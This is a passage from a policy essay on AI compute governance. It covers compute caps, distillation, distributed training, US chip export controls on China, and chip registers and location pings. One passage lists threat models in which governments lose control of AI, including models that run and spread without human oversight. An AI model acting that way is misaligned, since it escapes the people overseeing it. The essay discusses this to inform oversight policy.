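| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years |
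| 20-fold | 9 months | 1.5 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.1 years |

Each tenfold tightening of the limit delays a capability by the same amount, but may affect many more people. A government that wants to keep a capability out of reach permanently has to keep lowering the limit. If the compute needed for that capability falls tenfold each year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to 10^21 within three years, and inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller collections of chips.

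Automated research would weaken compute limits faster, because algorithmic progress comes largely from ordinary research and engineering, as Scher and Lisa Thiergart note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). If automation doubled the pace of this work, the compute needed for a given capability would fall 9-fold each year instead of 3-fold, and the actor with a tenth of the compute would wait about one year instead of two to reach it.

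### Why the gap to a rival can persist

A rival with less compute may never catch up, even as methods improve. If one country has ten times the compute of another and both use the same methods, each improvement multiplies their effective compute by the same factor, so the ratio stays at ten to one. The weaker country reaches the stronger one's earlier level, but by then the stronger one has advanced further.

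The length of the lag depends on how fast the leader is moving. Gundlach and colleagues cite a figure of about 4-fold annual growth in training compute for notable models. If methods also improve 10-fold a year, the leader's effective compute grows 40-fold a year, and a rival that always has a tenth of the leader's compute will trail by about seven and a half months. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The match is probably partly luck, since none of these growth rates is known precisely.

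In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho doubts that cleverness could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Although scarcity pushes researchers to economise, richer companies can run more experiments and pay higher salaries, and each side can copy the other's published methods. A competitor that learned of a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept making progress.

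A government that wants national advantage benefits from its rivals' lag in capability, which can last as long as the gap in compute does. Limiting compute only delays misuse, but the delay may give defenders time to prepare.

### Whether caps would slow the discovery of better methods

Researchers need compute to find better methods, so a strict enough cap might slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it, as well as the training of large models. Peter Barnett tested this idea in an earlier paper, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Where there was enough information, he estimated how much compute the experiments in each innovation's original paper had used.

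He considered two kinds of cap. A FLOP cap limits the total number of operations a researcher can use in a given period. A hardware cap limits the combined speed of the chips a researcher can own or use at once. The caps block different kinds of work. The experiments behind ZeRO, a technique for spreading a model's memory across many chips, used a negligible number of operations but a large cluster, so a hardware cap could block them even if a FLOP cap did not. Nine of the 36 innovations used negligible FLOP.

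Even a FLOP cap as strict as the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have excluded only about half of the innovations on the list, and so would a hardware cap of eight Nvidia H100 chips. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also thinks American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states, because they probably already have enough chips for the research.

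A hardware cap is even weaker than this count suggests, because a researcher can run a small cluster for longer. Eight H100s at their full rated speed could repeat all the experiments in the original Transformer paper, which took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, in about an hour and a half. The experiments behind the Chinchilla rule, at about 10^23 FLOP, would take five months. Real clusters run well below their rated speed, so both would take longer, but the cap would still only delay them.

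The count also weights every innovation equally, which is doubtful if Gundlach and colleagues are right that two changes produced most of the gains. A FLOP cap at GPT-2's level would have allowed the Transformer but excluded the Chinchilla experiments. Excluding half the innovations might therefore prevent far more or far less than half of the progress.

Barnett's estimates leave out failed experiments and much of the later work needed to show that an idea works in a large model. The second omission could be important, because many ideas that look good in small models work less well in large ones, and researchers under a compute cap couldn't find out which ones. But researchers short of compute would also waste less of it and might look for methods suited to small models. Barnett also had no access to the internal methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

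Caps may have more effect in the future. The compute used to develop a typical innovation was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median in 2028 would be around 10^24 FLOP, on hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. A cap at those levels might slow research noticeably. It would be 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

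A person who downloads an open-weight model doesn't need any training compute. Compute controls can therefore keep a capability that first appears in a closed model from the public only until an open-weight model also has it.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put this lag at about three months on 3 December. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the lag behind the true frontier is longer.

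The lag in cybersecurity seems to be longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. For slightly older models, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had found a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to trusted defenders. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, reported that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind.

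*How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but by 8 to 10 months on those whose questions are secret. Developers of open models may be tuning them to the public tests, in which case Raschka's figure of three months would underestimate the lag in general ability. But even ten months is a short time for a society to repair its software or strengthen its defences against disease.

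Limits on hardware offer little protection after that. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier models within a year or less. The lag could grow if developers stopped publishing their models, and some have wavered about whether to continue. Meta, once a prominent advocate of open models, reportedly planned to keep its next generation closed, then said it would eventually offer open versions. A limit on chips affects such decisions only indirectly.

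### Copying a model through its outputs

A developer can also learn from a closed model without having its files. The developer sends it many questions, collects the answers and trains another model on them, a process usually called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude.

Ho tentatively estimates that distillation makes training several times more efficient across a broad range of tasks, and sometimes far more on a narrow one. This reduces a tenfold compute gap but probably doesn't close it. Distillation also needs little data. About 4 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) were enough to distil the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

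Distilled models lose a lot of capability when they are much smaller than the original. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5 per cent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) scored 62.1 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 per cent. Distillation also can't replace all of a developer's own training, because models seem to need extensive trial and error to reason well across many settings.

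Chip controls do not stop a developer from buying answers from another company's model. That company can prevent this by blocking suspicious accounts, or by keeping its best models to itself or a few selected customers. Doing so reduces its sales and deprives honest users of the model.

### Training across scattered sites

Developers normally put the chips for a large training run close together because the chips have to exchange results constantly over very fast connections. Distributed training spreads the work over several sites. Methods such as DiLoCo greatly reduce the traffic between sites by letting each one train its own copy of the model for many steps before they combine their changes. Barnett's examples of recent work include Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that its developers trained over the internet with participants who did not have to trust one another.

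Distributed training does not reduce the total compute that a model needs, so it does little to help a country evade export controls that keep it short of chips overall. It is a much bigger problem for a treaty that monitors large clusters and exempts small ones. A cluster of eight H100s running at full rated speed can perform about 7 × 10^22 operations in 100 days, so 145 such clusters could together complete a run of 10^25 FLOP, around the lower end of what frontier models used in 2025. In practice, the run would need several times as many clusters, because chips run below their rated speed and slow connections waste time.

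Governments could respond by lowering the cluster size at which monitoring begins, or by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, which restricts the size of the model each can hold. Internet providers could look for the traffic pattern that distributed training produces, though Barnett warns that a competent adversary might disguise it. Algorithmic progress makes each of these tasks harder. If methods improved 10-fold in a year, a group that once had to hide 145 clusters would need only about 15.

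## United States chip export controls on China

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, long enough to see how such a policy works in practice. It has tightened the rules, loosened them and tightened them again, usually after companies found a legal way around the previous version or officials changed their minds about how fast AI would progress.

### From the first rules to the diffusion rule

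The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, issued the first rules. They required a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips, or chips bound for a Chinese supercomputer, and they covered some goods made in foreign factories. Suppliers also needed a licence to provide chipmaking tools to a factory in China that could make logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or certain advanced memory chips. BIS would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories and decide case by case for those owned by multinationals.

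The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives mainly military reasons for the controls: weapons of mass destruction, faster military decisions, autonomous military systems and human rights abuses. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) quotes a different explanation from Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*. He thinks "the real cause" was the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. Many experts believed at the time that developers could keep improving AI simply by using more data, larger models and more compute.

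These two reasons call for different rules. To keep weapons designers off supercomputers, a government has to watch a limited number of laboratories. But if compute produces powerful AI, any company with enough chips might train a model that the army could use, so the rules have to cover the whole country's chip supply.

Nvidia responded by making chips for China that stayed just under the limits. The 2022 rules covered chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the data exchange. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, counts 790,000 of the resulting A800 and H800 chips in China before the United States banned them too.

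The ban came in October 2023, when BIS dropped the test of connection speed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the new test relies on a measure called total processing performance (TPP). Roughly, TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. A data-centre chip needed a full licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance per square millimetre was high. Export Compliance Daily reported that the second condition was meant to stop buyers from replacing one powerful chip with several smaller ones.

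The same update extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries. It also applied the requirement to companies based in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo, wherever they bought chips. BIS would probably refuse to let an Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia buy an Nvidia H100, for example, but would let a French company's subsidiary there buy one. The update left a large gap, because a Chinese company that could no longer buy the chips abroad could still rent time on chips that somebody else owned.

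In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued a "diffusion rule" that created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, with easier terms for close allies and national caps for most other countries. India, Switzerland and Mexico would have faced caps (Crouse, 2025, *Trump Rescinds Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, Huawei Chip Exports Crackdown Remains*). Large data-centre operators could win approval to build abroad if they kept at least 75 per cent of their chips in allied countries and, for American operators, at least 50 per cent in the United States (Mondaq, *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*). The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models.

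Harithas (2025) called it naive to expect the countries under caps to accept permanent subordination. He thought they would try to join the top group, drift towards China or form their own bloc. The Trump administration raised a similar concern when it announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries.

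BIS promised a replacement but took 18 months to issue one. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached data centres used by Chinese AI companies, according to the Reuters report *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026).

### The H200 licences and Nvidia's halt

In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the best. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the details in January in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS had previously presumed it would refuse licences for such chips. It now considered applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, if the exporter met several conditions.

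The exporter had to certify that the sale would not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. Total shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of what American customers had received. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips before they left the country. The buyer had to screen its customers, and the exporter had to list remote users in China and several other countries. Military uses remained prohibited. The US government also collected a 25 per cent tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States.

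The volume limit is less strict than it appears because it depends on American purchases of the same product. It does not cap China's total compute, but it does guarantee that American customers have more H200s than Chinese customers. Americans can also buy newer chips.

China's import restrictions proved tighter than the US export controls. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters report, says that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. Several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 remained in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland.

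On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter ending 25 October. Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that the company's chair, Harvey Jones, spoke of national security pressures that were changing its market. American policy, Chinese policy or the company's caution could explain the decision.

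### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

By 2026 renting had become one of China's main sources of advanced compute. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, estimates that China remotely uses foreign compute equivalent to 1 million H100s in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 at arithmetic, so the rented supply was already larger than the stock of H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Firms such as Megaspeed filled data centres in South-East Asia with Nvidia chips and sold the computing time to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Megaspeed says it complies with American export law.

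Renting chips remotely was generally lawful because BIS did not regard it as an export. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces this position to a 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. The 2023 rules were based on who bought a chip and where it went, so they generally did not cover a Chinese customer logging in from Shanghai.

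A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, narrows that exemption. Anyone who ships or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, which is about 760 H200s. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they don't, they risk losing access to future chips.

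At full rated speed, 760 H200s would perform about 6.5 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, somewhat below the lower end of frontier training runs in 2025. BIS adds together sites that operate as a single system, but a Chinese developer might still rent just under the threshold from each of several unconnected companies. It would then have to train across scattered sites, and the methods for doing this are improving.

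The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to China. American companies with data centres there are exempt, though exporters must report the shipments. AsiaOne reports that the data-centre restriction does not cover the systems of online retailers and social media companies. Another part of the rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have TSMC make their chips. BIS also finally repealed most of the diffusion rule.

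### How large the compute gap is

CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. The gap in computing power would be wider because the American chips are faster. Nearly three-fifths of China's chips (2.7 million) were models that Nvidia had modified to comply with American rules. Much of China's supply was therefore legal, and Washington could have blocked it by setting lower thresholds earlier. The Chinese total excludes smuggled chips, which are hard to count, and chips rented abroad.

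Harithas thinks national totals matter less than the compute a country can gather for one laboratory. China doesn't need as many chips as the United States to train one excellent model, just as a country doesn't need the largest nuclear arsenal to deter an attack. He estimated that China could already gather 100,000 chips, enough to match the largest American training runs at the time, and might keep up as those runs grew to several hundred thousand chips. He expected a frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030, when a mix of smuggled, modified and domestic chips would no longer be enough.

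Satellite evidence suggests that China may be reaching that limit early. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centres in China. According to Cottier and Bye (2026), in the Epoch AI analysis *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, it has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. This comparison is weaker evidence about China's best laboratories, since a developer can use several sites or rent computing capacity abroad. Harithas also warned that China might hide large clusters inside industrial sites, such as aluminium smelters, that already use huge amounts of electricity.

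Electricity is China's main advantage. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China's rapid construction of power plants could help narrow the gap. Cheap, plentiful power makes it easier to run inefficient chips, but China first has to make enough of them. Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia because its chips are slower and it makes far fewer, according to Somala and Bye (2026) in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*. They expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but not to catch up, because export controls restrict the most important ways it could expand. Restrictions on chipmaking tools may matter more in the long run than restrictions on finished chips, because they limit how fast China can make replacements for the chips it cannot buy.

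### Smuggling and Chinese substitutes

Smuggling is reportedly widespread, and Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes Malaysia and Singapore as alleged grey markets. Its effect on the balance is hard to judge. A few thousand smuggled chips can be very valuable to a small laboratory, but a country would need hundreds of thousands to make much difference to a gap of almost 10 million. Smuggling on that scale would be hard to hide from suppliers, although Chinese companies could use chips without smuggling them by renting access.

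Chinese developers are also using more domestic chips. Brookings reports that the Chinese company Zhipu relied entirely on them for GLM-5, an open model with coding abilities similar to those of American rivals. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). This is weak evidence of whether Huawei can replace Nvidia for training, because a large training run is harder to spread over many weaker chips than serving customers is. But each Huawei chip that serves customers may free an Nvidia chip for training.

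The controls have probably made Chinese companies more willing to accept Huawei's weaknesses, though Beijing wanted self-reliance in any case, as its treatment of the H200 shows. In *AI*, a newsletter essay on Huawei's growing role, Parekh (2026) points out that in November Washington and the American AI laboratories acted at the same time against smuggled chips, rented chips and the copying of American models' outputs. So if Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much the chip rules contributed.

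### Costs to suppliers and third countries

Nvidia's current loss from the controls looks small. Now財經's *英偉達停止向中國出貨Hopper晶片 冇交代原因* (2026), a Hong Kong broadcaster's report, gives Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the same quarter as $107.6 billion, so the licensed sales to China made up about 2 per cent. That share understates the loss, because Nvidia would have sold far more in China if both governments had let it. But customers elsewhere are buying nearly everything the company can make. If chips are scarce, a ban on selling to China changes who gets them more than it reduces Nvidia's income.

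The burden on other countries depends heavily on which rule is in force. The diffusion rule would have rationed chips for countries that nobody accused of helping China. The November rule affects fewer countries, but a Malaysian data-centre company with no Chinese customers must now wait for a licence, while an American competitor next door does not have to. Chatham House argues that the frequent rule changes make it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, whose companies are deeply involved in the supply chain, to plan investments. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates into a more favoured group of countries, so a government's access to compute can depend on its relations with Washington that year.

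The controls also harm Chinese users with no ties to the military. The new threshold applies to the total compute that a data centre provides to companies from embargoed countries, so a small Chinese drug company could lose access to a few rented chips because the same data centre also serves a large AI developer.

### How beliefs about AI decide the policy

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argued in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026 that the right chip policy depends largely on whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence or level off for a long time, according to Brookings's summary. They would tighten controls "to the limits of enforceability" at every layer of the supply chain if superintelligence is achievable and hard for others to copy quickly, and China is racing to build it.

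The Brookings commentary, published the following month, accepts the link but draws the opposite conclusion. It describes AI scaling as stalled, with only modest gains on tests and leading models becoming hard to tell apart. If no decisive breakthrough was near, the commentary reasons, the United States had little to gain from a strict blockade and a large market to lose, so looser controls on chips such as the H200 were sensible.

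AI's mathematical proofs and the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic contradicted that premise in 2026. A narrower version of the claim is still possible. METR did not attribute the acceleration to faster growth in training compute, so progress can be rapid without depending more on ever larger training runs. But AI systems that do research need chips, both to run and to carry out their experiments. If they become a major source of progress, a chip shortage will limit how many AI researchers a country can run as well as how many models it can train, which would strengthen the case for controls as a way to slow a rival.

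The commentary's other arguments don't depend on a plateau, but they vary in strength. It says that Chinese companies built highly capable models despite the controls, and Chatham House makes the same point about DeepSeek. This refutes the view that the controls would stop Chinese AI altogether, but it doesn't show that they failed to slow it, because the right comparison is with what DeepSeek would have built with several times as many chips. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute.

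Brookings also warns that Chinese chips will replace American ones in the world's largest market. This is now a weaker argument for loosening the controls, because when Washington did loosen them, Beijing kept most of the chips out to protect its own industry. American sellers can't keep a market if the buyer's government is determined to replace them. The argument is stronger for countries such as Malaysia or Brazil, which have no comparable industry to protect and could turn to Huawei if American chips became too hard to get. Huawei's low output limits this risk for now.

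The commentary's most durable argument is that badly designed export controls have often backfired. It cites James Lewis of CSIS, who documented this history. Faster AI progress does not refute the argument, and the rule that allowed sales of the A800 and H800 is a good example of poor design. It let Nvidia send China hundreds of thousands of chips that BIS later judged nearly as good for training as the banned ones.

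Sullivan and Feldman's conclusion doesn't follow from the failure of Brookings' premise either, because it requires two more conditions. The first is that superintelligence would be hard to copy. Chinese models now trail American ones by about seven months, which is a long time in AI research but hardly a permanent advantage. The second is that China is racing to build superintelligence. A government racing at full speed would probably not leave 600,000 H200s in a warehouse, though it might if it thought a strong domestic chip industry was worth a short delay, or if its companies could rent the computing power they needed abroad. The November rule will test whether China is racing, because Beijing can now replace much of the lost rental capacity only by letting in American chips, and only if Nvidia is willing to resume sales.

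### National advantage

The case for the controls is strongest on national advantage. American law recognises limiting a rival's military strength as an aim, and most governments share it. Protecting a commercial lead is a weaker reason to impose losses on foreigners. The official aims have shifted towards this weaker reason, from weapons in 2022 to a general need to maintain the United States' "technological superiority" in the H200 rule.

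The controls also serve the aim. They restrict both the chips China can buy and those it can make, and the measured gap is wide. How much they delay the best Chinese models is harder to estimate. If Chinese developers have a third of the compute they would have without the controls, and effective compute at the frontier grows 40-fold a year, as in the earlier calculation, the shortage sets them back by about three and a half months. Armies usually take years to adopt new technology, so a delay of a few months in a model's release may hardly affect a war. The number of copies of a model that an army or an economy can run matters more, and a shortage of chips limits that number for as long as it lasts.

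The obvious milder measure would be to ban sales only to China's armed forces and their suppliers, but many chips would probably still reach them through other buyers. American officials cannot inspect a Chinese data centre without Beijing's consent, and the 2022 package included penalties for companies whose governments obstructed checks. The H200 policy was a more promising alternative because it capped volumes and required every shipment to be tested, but Beijing's import limits prevented a proper trial.

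The diffusion rule fails at this step because a rule aimed at data centres with large Chinese customers would address the same risk without rationing chips to Switzerland. The main part of the November rule does roughly that, and its exemption for online shops and social media avoids hurting people needlessly. The licence requirement for five whole countries is harder to defend. Like the Treasury's order against Bank Mellat, it singles out some businesses when others may pose the same risk, and the exemption for American owners makes this worse. BIS could answer that it can control and punish American companies more easily. That would justify asking foreign operators for more proof of who their customers are, but it doesn't explain why operators who provide that proof should still have to wait for a licence.

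The benefits of controls on chipmaking tools and the most powerful chips probably outweigh the burdens if AI is already militarily important, because the restriction lasts and the suppliers have other customers. This judgement does not depend on superintelligence, but it would weaken if Huawei caught up, because the military benefit would disappear while everyone still bore the burdens.

### Misuse

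The controls help against misuse mainly by delaying new Chinese open-weight models. This is a benefit because the best open-weight models are Chinese and already useful to attackers. But under the same assumption as before, the delay is about three and a half months, and achieving it means restricting chips for a country of 1.4 billion people.

A developer that tests a model and withholds its files if it is dangerous prevents more misuse than chip controls do and burdens everyone else far less. The United States cannot compel Chinese companies to do this, so this milder measure may require an agreement with Beijing. Even so, a few months' delay would not justify the controls if preventing misuse were their only aim. The delay is a modest extra benefit when a government has adequate military reasons to impose them.

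Since 2022, BIS has cited a different kind of misuse, surveillance and repression by the Chinese state. The controls are only loosely connected to this misuse too, because facial recognition needs much less compute than training a frontier model, and China already has millions of chips that can run it.

### Loss of control

The controls do not restrict the American companies most likely to build a dangerously powerful system first. Critics argue that the controls increase the danger, because a policy of staying ahead of China encourages American companies to see any caution as helping a rival, and gives Beijing a reason to invest more in its own AI and to distrust proposals for joint limits.

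Supporters reply that a lead gives developers time for safety work. If a rival is only two weeks behind, a developer that pauses to investigate a warning sign will lose its position. With a seven-month lead, it could spend three months on tests and still be ahead. This argument is sound, but only if developers actually use the time for safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another at least as closely as with any Chinese company, so a laboratory that paused alone would lose its place to another American one. Only a rule or an agreement that slowed all of them would let them use the national lead for safety work, and the export controls contain neither.

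Automated research could also shorten the lead. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress in both countries, the seven-and-a-half-month lag calculated earlier for a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would shrink to about four and a half months. If only the United States had AI systems that automate research, its lead would grow instead. That would give American laboratories more time to be careful, but it would also give the Chinese government more reason for alarm.

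So far, there is little sign that the controls make cooperation impossible. BIS released the November rule days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). He gave no details, so this is weak evidence of cooperation, but it counts against the claim that new restrictions rule out talks.

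The export controls could help or hinder a later treaty. China's shortage of chips gives it a reason to accept limits that would also bind the United States, which could offer to relax the controls in return. But the controls also encourage China to build a separate chip industry, which inspectors would have to monitor without help from Nvidia, TSMC or ASML. If a government's main fear is losing control of AI, the export controls are hard to justify unless it also plans to restrain its own companies or to trade the controls for an agreement that restrains everyone.

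## Preparing the means to slow AI without yet using them

An agreement to restrain every leading AI developer would need reliable ways to catch cheats that governments do not yet have. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of those developers asked the US government to help create them. In a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Because competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, they want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

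The signatories want to be able to slow down later, under rules that bind their competitors too, but they did not ask anyone to slow down now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause".

The signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an early count in which about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. SpaceX's AI division was absent. The signatures are good evidence that many people close to the work take rapid automation seriously, but they show agreement only on preparing.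 Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks survival depends on slowing what he calls a deadly race, while a colleague who also signed opposes stopping and promises to resist a permanent pause.

### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Barnett argues for preparing early. He lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, sorts them into four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

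| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware fails | Owners learn to fool the monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | |
| Training limits lose their force | | Distributed training improves; restrictions on research fail | Algorithms improve; new methods need far less training compute |
| Dangerous models exist | | | A developer trains one, releases one, or releases one that can run and spread without people |
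| Politics prevents action | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts between countries | |

Publishing a method or releasing a file is irreversible, unlike a government's decision. Losing track of chips is partly reversible, because a determined government could still find many of them, though doing so would be expensive.

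The tools the signatories want would do little about the last column. A register of chips does not stop researchers from finding better algorithms, and only limits on research or training would keep a dangerous model from existing. But tracking chips makes those developments less harmful. If better methods let a small cluster train a dangerous model, a government can still act for a while, but only if it knows where the small clusters are.

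Barnett wants governments to start before the danger is certain because he thinks they can't identify the point of no return in advance. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before training a model what it will be able to do. But this argument has no natural stopping point. It would have supported action in 2020, and it supports almost any precaution, so whether a precaution is worth taking depends on the burden it imposes.

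Barnett thinks the present drawbacks are relatively small. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting frontier development, and people who already want a halt have reason to value the option highly and give its drawbacks little weight. His ratings are also his own judgements, not measurements. But much of his reasoning doesn't depend on how dangerous he thinks AI is. Someone who thinks AI is fairly safe can still agree that chips are easier to record when they leave the factory than after they have been resold several times.

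### Registers and location checks

The simplest tool is a register of who owns which chips. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that chipmakers track their customers and that BIS collect the information. This needs no new technology, and because so few companies make the chips, a register of new ones could be fairly complete. Older chips would be harder to register, because smuggled ones leave few records and states may refuse to declare those in military data centres.

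A location check confirms that a chip is still where its owner says it is. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require such checks on exported AI chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods: inspections, statements by the company, and "pings", in which the chip signals its location.

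A ping can show that a chip is within a certain distance of a server, because no signal travels faster than light. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a random number to a chip that should be in nearby Malaysia, and the chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km in total, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so the chip is not there. Slow networks can only make a chip look further away than it is. An honest owner may therefore fail the check by accident, but a smuggler who has moved the chip out of range can pass only by extracting the key.

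The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether this is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says that Nvidia's staff told him "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when journalists asked it to confirm the remark. Both accounts may be partly true, because a chip that answers pings is fairly easy to build, but one that keeps its key secret from a government with a laboratory and several years to work on it is much harder.

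In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the version a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose the method and describes inspections only as "periodic". Owners who know the date can move chips before inspectors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and the department could address it by making inspections unannounced.

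The bill also gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. It was one of three chip-security bills that Congress was considering adding to its annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last lawmaker whose approval was still needed agreed on 3 December to add three chip-export bills, probably the same ones. If the defence bill becomes law that month, location checks may not start until December 2027. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a company to prefer AI to human researchers before then.

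Even perfect location checks would not show how people use a chip, so they would not catch remote renting. The bill also covers only chips outside the United States, although most AI chips are in American data centres. That suits enforcing export controls, but it is poor preparation for a mutual limit, because China would want to know about the American chips.

### Proving how much training took place

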